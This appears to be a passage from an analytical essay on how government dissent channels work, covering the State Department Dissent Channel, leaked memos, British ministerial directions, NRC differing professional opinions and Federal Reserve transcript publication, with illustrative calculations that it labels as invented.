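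A former diplomat who resigned over the Iraq war reached a similar conclusion in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), calling the channel "basically a fraud" and quoting Gurman's judgement that it does more to "pacify than empower dissenters". The writer had resigned rather than send a dissent message because resigning would carry the objection beyond the department.

### The licensed dissenter

James C. Thomson Jr., an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described a similar process before the Dissent Channel existed. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he wrote that colleagues had made the officials who doubted the war feel at home, which he called "the domestication of dissenters".

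Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak at each stage of the escalation, which then continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted enjoying it when his own superior called him "my favorite dove".

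Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials keep quiet about one decision so they can influence later ones. He writes that the urge "to live to fight another day" was overwhelming. Boyatt uses nearly the same words in his advice to dissenters, but he presents returning to work after a rejected dissent as a sensible option, along with transferring or resigning publicly.

The administration even used its doubters to calm critics outside government. A senior colleague of Thomson's who had doubts about the war spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, including meetings with Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

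Albert Hirschman discussed Ball's case in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and added that an official in the role of dissenter loses power because everyone knows what he will say and his colleagues can discount it in advance.

Some invented numbers show how the discount works. Suppose leaders think a policy has a 30 percent chance of being a mistake, and an adviser objects to 90 percent of mistaken policies and 10 percent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's objection should raise their estimate to

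0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 percent

A devil's advocate might object to 95 percent of mistaken policies and 80 percent of sound ones. The same calculation then puts the chance that a policy he objects to is mistaken at about 34 percent, so his objection barely changes leaders' minds. This covers only what they learn from the fact that he objected, and they could still find his reasons convincing if they listened to them.

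Hirschman's point applies less well to the Dissent Channel than to Ball, because a Secretary can't predict the objection of an officer who has never written before. He might still discount a frequent writer like Arthur Purcell. Thomson's point about conscience applies more easily, because the duty to reply to every message, whoever wrote it, can reassure officials that they have considered the other side.

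Thomson allowed that domesticated dissent could do some good. He thought the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966.

### Burton on Gaza

Gurman objects to what the channel hides from the public. In *The "Blob" Is Furious About Gaza. But That's Not Enough*, former US diplomat Josef Burton (2024) argues instead that officials who opposed President Biden's support for Israel were wrong to address their superiors, even if their messages leaked.

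He explains this mainly by class. During the Cold War, he writes, wealthy men with social connections ran foreign policy and could change it by stating an opinion. The government later recruited thousands of specialists, many from state universities, who owed their positions to expertise and often believed they were unfit for other work. Their jobs included checking whether allies followed rules such as the Leahy Law, which bars military aid to foreign units that violate human rights.

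Burton thinks this training led them to expect that accurate information would make the government follow its own rules. He regards the war as a genocide and believes senior officials knew what they were doing, so another memo to Blinken could not correct them. He therefore wants dissenters to go "outside the institutions" and join protest movements.

This objection is strong against dissent that supplies facts leaders already have, but weaker when leaders are misinformed or divided. Burton also offers little evidence that going public would have worked better. By his own account, officials had leaked repeatedly and several had resigned publicly, yet American support continued. He could answer that leaks and resignations are individual acts, and that only a mass movement has enough political power.

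### Three accounts of the same silence

Gurman expects dissent to have little influence as long as it stays secret, unlike people who trust confidential argument or the threat of publicity to sway leaders. If she is right, leaders will welcome dissent in general, reply politely and leave the policy unchanged, as most of them did in the leaked cases.

In the simple model of the threat of publicity, a channel could even reduce the dissenters' influence. The 51 signers won a concession because leaders expected to lose 40 by refusing and only 30 by conceding. Suppose the channel makes the signers feel heard and cuts each one's chance of leaking from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The chance of a leak falls to about 14 percent, and leaders refuse because they now expect to lose only 14 by doing so.

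On this reasoning, leaders who threaten dissenters damage a useful arrangement. Gurman made this point in 2017 about Sean Spicer's remark that diplomats who dissented from the travel ban could go. She thought the remark ended a working détente that gave diplomats a regulated place to object and presidents less reason to feel threatened by them.

### Reformers, careers and useful warnings

The channel's origins only partly fit Gurman's argument. The department granted the right to dissent in February 1971, four months before the Pentagon Papers appeared. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) credits reformers and earlier dissenters with winning that right. Younger diplomats were also pressing for change through their professional association. In an oral history recorded by ADST, Boyatt says the "Young Turks" saw that a recognised union could win reforms more easily.

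Gurman acknowledges that reformers helped inspire the channel. The historian Seth Offenbach found her 2011 journal article on the subject convincing overall, but noted that she did not establish Nixon's direct role or cite his presidential archives. The evidence of a wish to contain dissent is clearer for Macomber, who seems to have wanted both internal debate and fewer leaks.

The number of messages is harder to reconcile with the idea of a safety valve. If officers used the channel to vent their anger, they should have used it most when they were angriest. By AFSA's count, they sent 75 messages during Jimmy Carter's four years in office, about 19 a year, but 84 in the next 12 years under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, or 7 a year. Bird's interviewees said that Carter's administration had encouraged dissent and that many officers were afraid to dissent under Reagan. In 2002, as George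 W. Bush prepared to invade Iraq, officers sent one message through the channel.

One message can't have released much pressure. Either few diplomats objected to the war at that stage, or those who did kept quiet or spoke elsewhere. Fear can keep dissent from the public without a dissent channel, and so can Thomson's effectiveness trap. Gurman's point about public relations still holds, because even a channel that hardly anyone uses can make leaders look open to dissent.

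The careers of dissenters are mixed evidence. Gurman writes that the department dismissed remarkably few dissenters and promoted many to senior positions. After Boyatt lost the Cyprus job, colleagues found him a year of study at the department's Senior Seminar. He later described this as being "laundered" for future use. He then became deputy head of the embassy in Chile, followed by ambassador to Upper Volta and Colombia. Decades after the crisis, Kissinger told a lunch of retired diplomats that Boyatt's memorandum was prescient and had not received the attention it deserved.

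Boyatt also reports that most winners of AFSA's awards for constructive dissent reached the senior ranks and became ambassadors more often than other diplomats. A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recommended Gurman's book but complained that she seemed unaware of the awards. The awards show that colleagues respected dissent, but a jury picks the winners, who may have been unusually able officers anyway. Not all of them prospered. Tex Harris used the channel in 1977 after his reports on human rights in Argentina angered his ambassador. He received very poor evaluations, and when he won an award in 1984, he had not been promoted since that posting.

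Promoting internal dissenters would also fit with an effort to contain dissent, since a department that wants objections to stay internal has reason to reward people who keep them there. A better test would compare the careers of internal dissenters with those of equally able colleagues who went public.

Leaders can still learn something new from dissent that is kept from the public. Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel*, by a diplomat with 40 years' service, argues that the channel can alert them to problems others have overlooked or buried, and can point out weaknesses in a policy, as the Bosnia message did. The author never used the channel and sometimes changed policy by other bureaucratic means. Blinken told senators in 2021 that he had "factored" what he read in dissent messages into his thinking and actions,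 although he would have said the same if he had only wanted to look receptive.

Cyrus Vance's change of mind over Cambodia's UN seat is stronger evidence, because junior officers persuaded him without any known publicity. It shows that dissent messages sometimes get a real hearing. Gurman claims only that the channel has had little effect on policy, and the Vance case is consistent with that because the East Asia bureau won him back.

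Bird's argument would be much stronger with testimony from officers who had planned to go to a reporter but sent a dissent message instead. None of the officers she quotes describes doing this. Some of them would probably have stayed silent without the channel, in which case the channel gave their objections a small audience without depriving the public of anything it would otherwise have heard.

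## What secret, leaked and published dissents achieved

The three explanations of dissent's influence predict different outcomes for messages that stay secret, messages that leak, and objections that the rules make public.

| What happens to the objection | If private argument persuades | If the threat of publicity works | If the channel contains dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays secret | Best chance of success | Success where leaders feared a leak | Polite reply, same policy |
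| It leaks before leaders reply | Leaders harden their position | Little effect, because the damage is done | Some effect if the public objects |
| It leaks after a refusal | Leaders harden their position | Some effect if leaders must decide again | Some effect if the public objects |
| The rules require publication | Less candour, fewer changes of mind | Leaders give way early to avoid it | More influence than a secret channel has |

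A secret success can't decide between the first two accounts unless we also know what the leaders were worried about.

### Secret and leaked messages compared

Of the more than twenty secret messages that Bird described, two (under 10 percent) changed a policy. Of the nine definite dissent messages that leaked between 2016 and 2025, only the child soldiers memo (11 percent) was followed by a policy change that came without a court order or a new president.

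These rates are practically the same. If leaders accepted 10 percent of all messages whether or not they leaked, there would be a 61 percent chance of at least one success among nine leaked messages. The groups also differ in what they asked for. Bird counted road signs in Panama as a success, while the leaked messages mostly opposed decisions that a president had made or backed.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, who compared dissent procedures at six federal agencies, describe some more recent messages that did not leak. They found evidence that dissent had sometimes improved policy but "few public success stories". Their best example from the State Department is an early 2013 message in which the diplomat David Holmes argued that overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hampering American diplomacy in South Asia. The diplomats' union gave him an award and said his message had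 made the department's leaders reassess their approach. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special representative's office that Holmes had criticised, and the Trump administration abolished the post.

Holmes may well have influenced the plan, but the account of his influence comes mainly from the union that honoured him. He also criticised an organisation chart, so leaders could accept his argument without reversing a policy they had defended in public.

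Elzar Camper, a security specialist, had a smaller success in 2017 with a proposal to give the department's security bureau more power to vet visa applicants. Senior officials thanked him but did not engage with his main points. The bureau's leaders, who stood to gain from the proposal, used parts of it as talking points with White House staff. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, learned that someone had raised his message at a National Security Council meeting. Policy planning staff later told him informally that the message had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

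Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call the Dissent Channel a "reporting" mechanism, which succeeds if leaders learn of a different view and consider it. Cassidy's message succeeded by that standard, although it changed nothing in Iraq. But most leaked messages would also count as successes, since leaders could hardly miss them.

There are too few cases to usefully compare early leaks with late ones. The Syria and travel ban memos leaked early and persuaded neither president. The child soldiers memo is the only one known to have leaked after a formal refusal, and a new Secretary of State had taken over before the list changed.

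### Why leaks and results are hard to connect

Major disputes attract more signers, more reporters and more determined opposition from leaders. A leak could therefore help dissenters and still appear useless. Suppose that leaders accept 10 percent of objections to minor policies and 4 percent of objections to major ones, and that a leak doubles an objection's chance of acceptance. Officials send 300 minor objections, none of which leaks, and 20 major ones, half of which leak. Leaders would then accept 8 percent of the leaked objections and almost 10 percent of the secret ones. Someone who compared only those two rates would conclude that leaks slightly hurt dissenters.

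Dissenters also have more reason to leak when they expect to lose. Those who still hope to persuade the Secretary have a reason to keep quiet, as Thomas Boyatt did over Cyprus. He told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that he stood by his decision not to give his memo to Congress or the press, because doing so would have turned managers against his argument. Yet he had also written that he had "been haunted by that decision since". If officials who have hope keep quiet and those who have none leak, leaked messages will fail more often than secret ones even if leaking has no effect on the outcome.

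How much a leaked memo contributes to a policy change is very hard to measure, because there are usually other causes too. Lawsuits stopped the first travel ban, and elections ended several of the disputed policies. A leaked memo may still contribute, for example by giving critics in Congress better arguments.

The most serious problem is that when a threat of publicity succeeds, nobody leaks the message. Suppose dissenters send 100 messages to leaders who care only about avoiding bad press. The leaders give way on 30, which stay secret because the dissenters are satisfied. The dissenters leak half of the other 70. A historian would later find 35 leaked messages, none of which succeeded, and 65 secret messages, 30 of which did. She would probably conclude that private argument works almost half the time and that leaking is pointless, even though fear of leaks had produced every concession.

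The numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of successful leaks is poor evidence against the threat of publicity. It isn't evidence for the threat either, because leaders who are truly open to private argument would leave much the same record, in which successful dissents stay private and failed ones become public.

### Did a leak lead to the Dayton Accords?

The Bosnia protest is the usual example of a leaked dissent that worked, but the Congressional Research Service does not name anyone who credits it with leading to the Dayton Accords.

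The threat of publicity did not work in this case. If officials had changed course to keep the protest out of the newspapers, its authors would have had little reason to leak it, so the leak suggests that they had not yet got what they wanted. Any later influence must have come from the publicity itself or from officials slowly coming to accept the argument.

The protest more plausibly led to the Clinton administration's May 1993 proposal to bomb Serb forces than to Dayton, because the proposal came only weeks after the press reported the letter from the twelve Balkan specialists. But Clinton had already called for tougher action in Bosnia during his 1992 campaign, so he may have needed little persuading.

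By the time NATO began its sustained bombing in August 1995, Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July, and a Croatian offensive had driven Serb forces out of large areas that summer. Either event would have strengthened the case for intervention without any dissent from the State Department. The protest may have made bombing a more familiar option inside the government because officials remembered its arguments, but that would not be evidence that leaders yield to the prospect of a leak.

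### British objections that force a written order

In Britain, publication is part of the procedure for one kind of official objection. The most senior official in each government department, the permanent secretary, is also its "accounting officer" and answers directly to Parliament for its spending. An accounting officer can formally object to a minister's spending decision if it fails any of four Treasury tests, as the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains:

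- Regularity, which means that the department has the legal power and the authority from Parliament and the Treasury to spend the money.
- Propriety, which means that the spending meets the standards Parliament expects of public business.
- Value for money, compared with other options or with doing nothing.
- Feasibility, which means that the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

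Suppose a minister wants to lend public money to a failing company and the permanent secretary expects most of it to be lost. She first raises her concerns with the minister. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World, a magazine for officials, that "a long period of vigorous argument" follows. If the minister insists, the permanent secretary has a duty to ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Once she has it, she must carry out the decision, but the minister is now responsible for it, and the direction protects her when a parliamentary committee asks where the money went.

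Since 2011 the government has normally published these directions, according to its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*. A minister who overrides the objection can therefore expect a public document recording that he did so, but if he drops the plan, there is no direction to publish. This is close to the ideal form of the threat of publicity because exposure is almost certain unless he concedes, whereas leaders facing a petition with a thousand signers can't count on avoiding exposure by conceding.

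Directions that must stay confidential are an exception. News that officials thought a rescue was poor value could frighten a company's creditors into demanding their money. In such cases the accounting officer sends the direction to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and tells them when she expects it to become public, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. When the Treasury was asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, it replied that it did not publish that information, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

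Public counts are therefore minimums. Older counts may also contain mistakes, since the Treasury admitted to Parliament that it had left a 2001 direction off its list (Hansard, 2002).

| Period | Directions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to early 2015 | 55 | Institute for Government |
| 2011 to 2014 | None published | *Ministerial Directions* |
| 2018 | 7 | Civil Service World |
| 2019 | 5 | Civil Service World |
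| 2020 | 19 | Civil Service World |

Another Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament put the number published since April 2011 at 41. If that answer was given after the pandemic, as seems likely from the size of the total, about three-quarters of the 41 came from the years 2018 to 2020.

In every one of these cases the minister went ahead, because a direction is an order to go ahead. The published list therefore includes only the accounting officers' objections that failed. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, writes that ministers who receive such a warning "will normally decide to pursue other options", though he gives no figure for how often they do. Those successful objections end in private conversation and never reach the list. If the threat of publicity works, leaked objections should likewise be the ones that failed.

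The years without a published direction are ambiguous for the same reason. Ministers may have backed down whenever an official objected, which would mean the new rule worked. Or officials may have hesitated to demand a document that would embarrass their minister, which would mean publication weakened dissent.

Directions became much more common in 2020, and most concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, overrode doubts about value for money in six directions published that June alone. Others let the health and welfare departments exceed their spending limits. Sharma probably had little to fear from publication, since voters could see why the government was rushing money to businesses. Some officials may even have welcomed the direction as protection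 from blame for spending they privately thought necessary. Guaranteed publicity puts pressure on ministers only if they expect the public to side with the official.

The British system also puts the objector in a much stronger position than the Dissent Channel does. A permanent secretary already advises the minister directly, and the rules oblige her to object, which makes it harder to call her disloyal. She has to judge only whether spending meets the Treasury's tests, not whether the policy is wise. These advantages could explain much of her influence even if the government published nothing.

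### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, also publishes some of its dissents, but only after it has settled them. It created its "differing professional opinion" process in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Staff can use it to challenge an established technical, legal or policy position, but they should normally try to resolve the matter informally first.

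The agency's current directive, NRC (2023), sets out the steps. An engineer who thinks the agency was wrong to let a damaged reactor keep running would proceed as follows:

1. She files a form that describes the agency's position, her disagreement, the consequences for safety and what she would do instead. She can suggest members for a review panel and say whether she wants the file made public at the end.
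2. A programme manager screens the form, ideally within 10 business days, and may bring her together with the decision-maker to look for a quick settlement.
3. A panel of specialists independent of the issue investigates and writes a report, with a target of 75 business days.
4. A senior manager considers the report and issues a written decision with reasons, normally within 30 business days. The panel's findings do not bind him.
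5. She can appeal within 15 business days, usually to the agency's executive director for operations. The appeal decision is final.

The agency aims to finish the first four steps in 135 business days, or about six months. Throughout the process, the dissenter must still carry out work based on a final decision she disagrees with.

Management considers releasing the file only after the case closes. It decides what to withhold, and the author can ask it to remove her name. While a case is open, only people who need the records may see them, and nobody may use them to influence the panel or the decision-maker. The author therefore can't use early publication as leverage. But a manager who rejects a sound objection knows that outsiders may later read both the objection and his reasons.

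Publicity can come long after a dissent has been decided. In one case, an NRC employee challenged how the agency was closing a long-running safety question known as Generic Safety Issue 191. A panel issued its report in March 2009, and an appeal decision followed in November. The employee asked for public release in March 2010, and the agency released the documents on 1 June, more than six months after the final decision, according to NRC (2010).

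The NRC's dissent process does change some decisions. *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program* (Fitzgerald, Boger and colleagues, 2002) examined all 47 cases since 1994 to find employees who deserved recognition. The reviewers judged 13 submissions (28 percent) significant enough to qualify, although the agency had already rewarded six of the employees who filed them. They recommended special awards for two of the other seven, whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". At least two of the 47 cases, or 4 percent, therefore changed a decision. The true share could be a good deal higher, because the review does not describe what the six earlier winners achieved.

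Later figures are more encouraging but less direct. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn by its author. The agency surveyed the 12 authors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Authors who had left, perhaps because they were unhappy with the result, were not surveyed. The figures also don't show how many of the 24 decisions favored the author's position.

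In 2019 an NRC employee who had objected to the agency's handling of a new type of reactor fuel lost at first and then appealed. The executive director thanked him and said that the agency had made or would make "several important changes" to its procedures. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that changed or clarified policies were "not uncommon" results of dissent at the NRC. They think the NRC's process, which tries to resolve disagreements, is much more likely to produce identifiable changes than the Dissent Channel, which only reports them.

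Some objectors convinced a panel, but that did not always mean they won. After a backup generator failed at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the agency let the reactor run with only one backup generator for up to 62 days, although its licence allowed 10. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes how staff objected and a panel faulted the approval, but a senior manager had the final say. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* reports that panels also upheld objections about the Columbia and Cooper plants. The Cooper objection was that the agency had been too strict in citing the plant for things that broke no rule.

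The NRC's better record has several possible causes. Its disputes are often technical, so a panel can check a calculation or read a regulation, whereas no panel could have established whether air strikes would make Bashar al-Assad negotiate. The agency also has to investigate and give reasons. Publicity probably explains less, because it comes after the decision. Even then, a file becomes public only if the author asks and management agrees, or if someone obtains it under the freedom of information law. On balance, the NRC's record is evidence that confidential argument can work if someone independent has to examine it.

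NRC managers do mind publicity, though. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official who had himself filed objections, complained in 2017 about executives who said that the agency got "too much negative public and media attention" when staff used the dissent process. He was describing executives who resented dissenters, not ones who had become more willing to agree with them. In a 2016 survey cited by Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, every dissenter who responded reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In the agency's earlier survey, eight of nine dissenters felt they had been treated fairly. Both surveys were small, and their results can both be true, since a panel can hear a dissenter fairly even if her own office treats her coldly.

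Investigation also takes time. Most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, though the target was 120. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) has called for the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". A simpler process might suit minor disagreements, but if managers could skip the investigation, the procedure would start to resemble the Dissent Channel.

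The NRC has a separate process for staff who object to a draft before the agency adopts it. From 2010 to 2018, staff used it almost 15 times a year, compared with a little over three times a year for differing professional opinions. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach give no success rate for either process, but an objection to a draft should be easier to accept because nobody has to reverse an official position.

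### Evidence that would settle the question

Counting more leaked messages will not be enough to show whether leaking makes leaders more likely to accept them, because fewer than 20 leaks are known and the leaked messages are not a random sample. Even if leaders accepted 20 percent of leaked messages and only 10 percent of secret ones, a large difference, researchers would need about 200 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test.

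Comparing declassified messages and replies with later policy papers would be more useful, especially if historians also checked them against the dates of any leaks. If officials adopted the dissenter's reasons, that would suggest private argument persuaded them. Evidence that they discussed press coverage and then conceded while still rejecting those reasons would suggest the threat of publicity moved them. The telephone transcript of William Rogers and Henry Kissinger discussing the Dhaka telegram is this kind of evidence, although neither man conceded. Cases in which leaders conceded before any leak would be the most valuable to study, because the two explanations are hardest to tell apart there.

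The same papers would help test Gurman's view. If most of the replies the National Security Archive has obtained merely restated existing policy, and the objections never appeared in later papers, it would be hard to argue that the channel had much hidden influence.

In Britain, researchers would need to find the occasions when an accounting officer prepared to ask for a direction and the minister backed down. Retired permanent secretaries could at least say how often this happened. The NRC would be easier to study because its public case files contain the objection, the panel's report and the manager's decision. Researchers could count how often the panel agreed with the objector and how often the manager agreed with the panel.

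After losing a lawsuit, the State Department must release dissent messages once they are more than 25 years old, but Van Schooten and Schwellenbach noted in 2020 that it had published nothing in the two years since its first batch. The Syria memo will reach that age in 2041. The Bosnia messages had passed it by 2018, so a historian could request them now, along with any replies from the department.

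## Whether leaks silence later dissenters

The State Department resisted releasing its old dissent messages for about two decades because it thought disclosure would stop officers from writing new ones. Officers who expect outsiders to read a message may soften it or never send it. Leaders may also become more hostile to dissent, or stop asking for candid advice, if they expect either to appear in a newspaper.

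In 2017, State Department lawyers warned Rex Tillerson about leaks in a memo sent less than three weeks after he became Secretary. Acting legal adviser Richard Visek, who wrote it, began by explaining when a Secretary may keep internal deliberations from the public, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The memo itself leaked, which showed how little control the department had over its documents, but not whether leaks make officials less candid.

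### A diplomat refused his own message

From 1991 to 1994, Wayne Merry ran the section of the US embassy in Moscow that reported on Russian politics. In March 1994 he completed a 70-paragraph message arguing that Washington was pushing radical market reform on Russia and neglecting the rule of law. He predicted that the policy would fail economically and turn Russia against the West.

In *1994 Moscow Embassy Dissent Channel Message*, Merry recalls that colleagues refused to clear his message. Ambassador Thomas Pickering offered to send it through normal distribution, labelled as one officer's view. The Treasury's representative at the embassy objected that this "would give Larry Summers", a senior Treasury official, "a heart attack". After weeks of argument, Merry gave up and used the Dissent Channel. He now regrets this because the message then played almost no part in the wider debate in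 Washington.

After he retired, Merry asked for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The department refused in 2003 and later rejected his appeal. In its refusal letter, which The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* quotes without naming Merry, the department argued that releasing dissent messages "would inhibit the willingness of Department personnel to avail themselves of" the channel. Merry thinks "just the opposite is the case". He doesn't explain why, but an officer might well be more willing to write if somebody outside a small circle would eventually read the message.

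The refusal makes more sense as protection for the department than for Merry, since he already knew what he had written and could have published his copy. The legal basis was the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold a document that is both "pre-decisional" (written before a decision) and "deliberative" (part of the discussion that leads to one). The privilege exists to encourage frank advice, but it belongs to the government, so an author's consent doesn't remove it.

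The department applied the privilege to every dissent message. The National Security Archive's *Complaint* (2017), which began the research group's lawsuit, describes the group's 1997 request for all the messages and replies. In 2005 a departmental panel withheld about 530 documents completely. It waived the privilege for 67 others but released only seven of those in full. The label "pre-decisional" fits poorly when a dissent objects to a policy already in force, though the department could answer that a dissent is advice about the next decision.

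In 2016, Congress ended the privilege for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them. The Archive eventually obtained Merry's message through a lawsuit and published it in December 2024 (National Security Archive, *The Long Telegram of the 1990s*, 2024). It also gave Merry the official reply, which he had never seen. The department had sent it to Moscow in September 1994, after he left.

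Merry's career also includes a leak that did not silence him. In late 1992 someone gave CBS News a classified cable in which he had predicted a political crisis in Russia, and the presenter Dan Rather read part of it on air. The Tokyo stock market opened in turmoil, and the Treasury wanted Merry fired, although he blames the panic on a badly translated interview with a former CIA director. A year later he correctly warned that Russian voters would reject the reformers Washington favoured, and then he wrote the dissent. He was an unusually stubborn officer, but he also credits his ambassadors and their deputies with supporting him throughout.

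### The Kabul cable

On 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul sent Secretary of State Antony Blinken a dissent message. They warned of a possible Taliban takeover and urged the State Department to start an airlift, according to a source cited in NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month* (2021). They also wanted Washington to describe Taliban atrocities more bluntly. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

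The Wall Street Journal revealed the message four days later, according to *Secret State Department cable warned of Afghan collapse in July, report says* (Massie, 2021). The American Prospect reports that the message had never reached the White House, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, learned of it from the newspaper. If that is right, secrecy had a serious drawback here, because Sullivan's staff were coordinating the withdrawal.

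Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Michael McCaul, its leading Republican, both asked to read the message in August 2021. McCaul became chairman in January 2023 and renewed the request in a series of letters. According to PBS, the department sent a letter on 22 March offering a briefing on the contents instead.

At a hearing the next day, Blinken repeated that dissenters relied on the department to protect their identities and warned of "a chilling effect on the willingness of others to come forward", according to the transcript in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Questions Blinken on Continued Failure to Produce Dissent Cable, Threatens Subpoena* (2023). McCaul replied with a statement from Thomas Boyatt, who answered the claim of a chilling effect with "Bullshit". Henry Kissinger had withheld Boyatt's Cyprus memorandum from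 Congress in 1975.

McCaul signed a subpoena on 27 March. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in *McCaul Subpoenas Dissent Channel Cable, Response from State Department* (2023) that he had offered to read the document privately without taking a copy. The State Department provided written summaries and, on 27 April, a briefing. McCaul found both inadequate and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress, according to the committee's *McCaul Threatens to Hold Blinken in Contempt if State Continues to Withhold* (2023).

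The department then offered to show McCaul the message with the signers' names blacked out. He accepted that condition, according to Newsday's *GOP pauses Blinken contempt push after gaining access to classified Afghanistan cable*. He and Meeks read the message and the official reply at the department on 23 May. Six days later, McCaul (2023) wrote to Blinken that the dissenters had predicted events with remarkable accuracy. In June the department gave the whole committee access. McCaul called this the first time it had let Congress view a dissent message, according to Courthouse News' *Deal on Afghanistan withdrawal docs brings House GOP to drop Blinken subpoena*.

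Blacking out the names met Blinken's concern about identities, but politicians still read what the signers had written for a few senior officials. The American Conservative accused Blinken of breaking faith with the signers. It also pointed out that their colleagues in Kabul and the department's senior management already knew who they were. Those were the people who could affect their promotions, so showing Congress the text without names added little risk.

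### Whether officers stopped writing

If exposure deters dissent, officers should have sent fewer messages after August 2021 and fewer still after June 2023. The department has published no yearly counts for that period, so the available evidence is indirect.

Eric Rubin's later praise for the channel carries weight because he had predicted harm. Government Executive's *State, Union Say Complying With House Subpoena Would Create Chilling Effect* (2023) quotes his warning that March, as president of the diplomats' union, that failing to protect dissent could create "a fear of disclosure or retaliation". In December, six months after the committee gained access, he told a union panel that the channel was "healthier now than at any point in my 38-year career". Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) reports that union officials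 and employees credited leaders who welcomed criticism. Rubin was giving an impression rather than a count of messages, but officers had just sent several about Gaza, including one with 100 signers.

Rubin had also helped draft a widely publicised dissent on Bosnia in the 1990s, and the publicity did not stop him from later becoming an ambassador.

Earlier leaks did not stop dissent either. The Syria memo appeared in the New York Times in June 2016, and seven months later about 1,000 people signed the travel ban memo. That memo leaked too, and the dissent memo on child soldiers followed in July 2017. The busiest year on record for dissent was 1977, two years after a House committee subpoenaed Boyatt's memorandum. But these examples can't rule out a smaller effect, because an officer who decides not to write leaves no record.

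Even with complete yearly counts, a researcher might not detect a drop in dissent after a leak. If officers normally sent nine messages a year and a leak reduced that to 7.2, a fall of 20 percent, the researcher would need about 39 years of counts on each side of the leak to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the leak halved the number of messages, five or six years on each side would be enough. These estimates assume that the counts otherwise vary only by chance. Real counts vary more, because new presidents and wars also affect them.

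Officers could also send as many messages as before but make them blander, which no count would reveal.

### What publication did to debate at the Federal Reserve

The best measurements of how publicity affects candour come from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks meet as the Federal Open Market Committee to set interest rates. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from the House Banking Committee, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. The Open Market Committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

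Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would see it. No such record exists for the Dissent Channel.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared transcripts from Greenspan's chairmanship before and after the 1993 change, coding whether each speaker agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Votes alone would have missed much of the disagreement, because members often objected in discussion and then voted with the chairman. In a 2005 study of the transcripts from 1989 to 1997, Meade had found disagreement over the short-term interest rate in about 30 percent of members' statements of position, compared with dissent in about 7.5 percent of votes. She and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after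 1993.

Publicity may not have been the only cause. Greenspan's reputation was growing and the economy was recovering from a recession, so members may have had less reason to argue with him.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to separate these causes in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing newer members with experienced ones. A change in the economy should affect both groups, but if publicity matters, it should change newcomers' behaviour more because they are still making their reputations. They used software to sort the words spoken at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 1993.

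They found that publicity had both good and bad effects. Each meeting includes a discussion of the economy and another of what to do about interest rates. When discussing the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to experienced members, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. When discussing interest rates, newcomers joined in less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan talked about.

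Hansen and his colleagues also measured influence by checking whether other members, including Greenspan, later took up the topics a speaker had raised. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, and the researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. Their measure tracks only topics, though, and a committee can discuss a newcomer's topic at length without accepting the newcomer's opinion.

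These studies support the claim that publicity reduces open disagreement. They also weaken the claim that secrecy always produces better advice, because members prepared more thoroughly when they expected an audience. A diplomat who thinks a message may leak could likewise check its facts more carefully.

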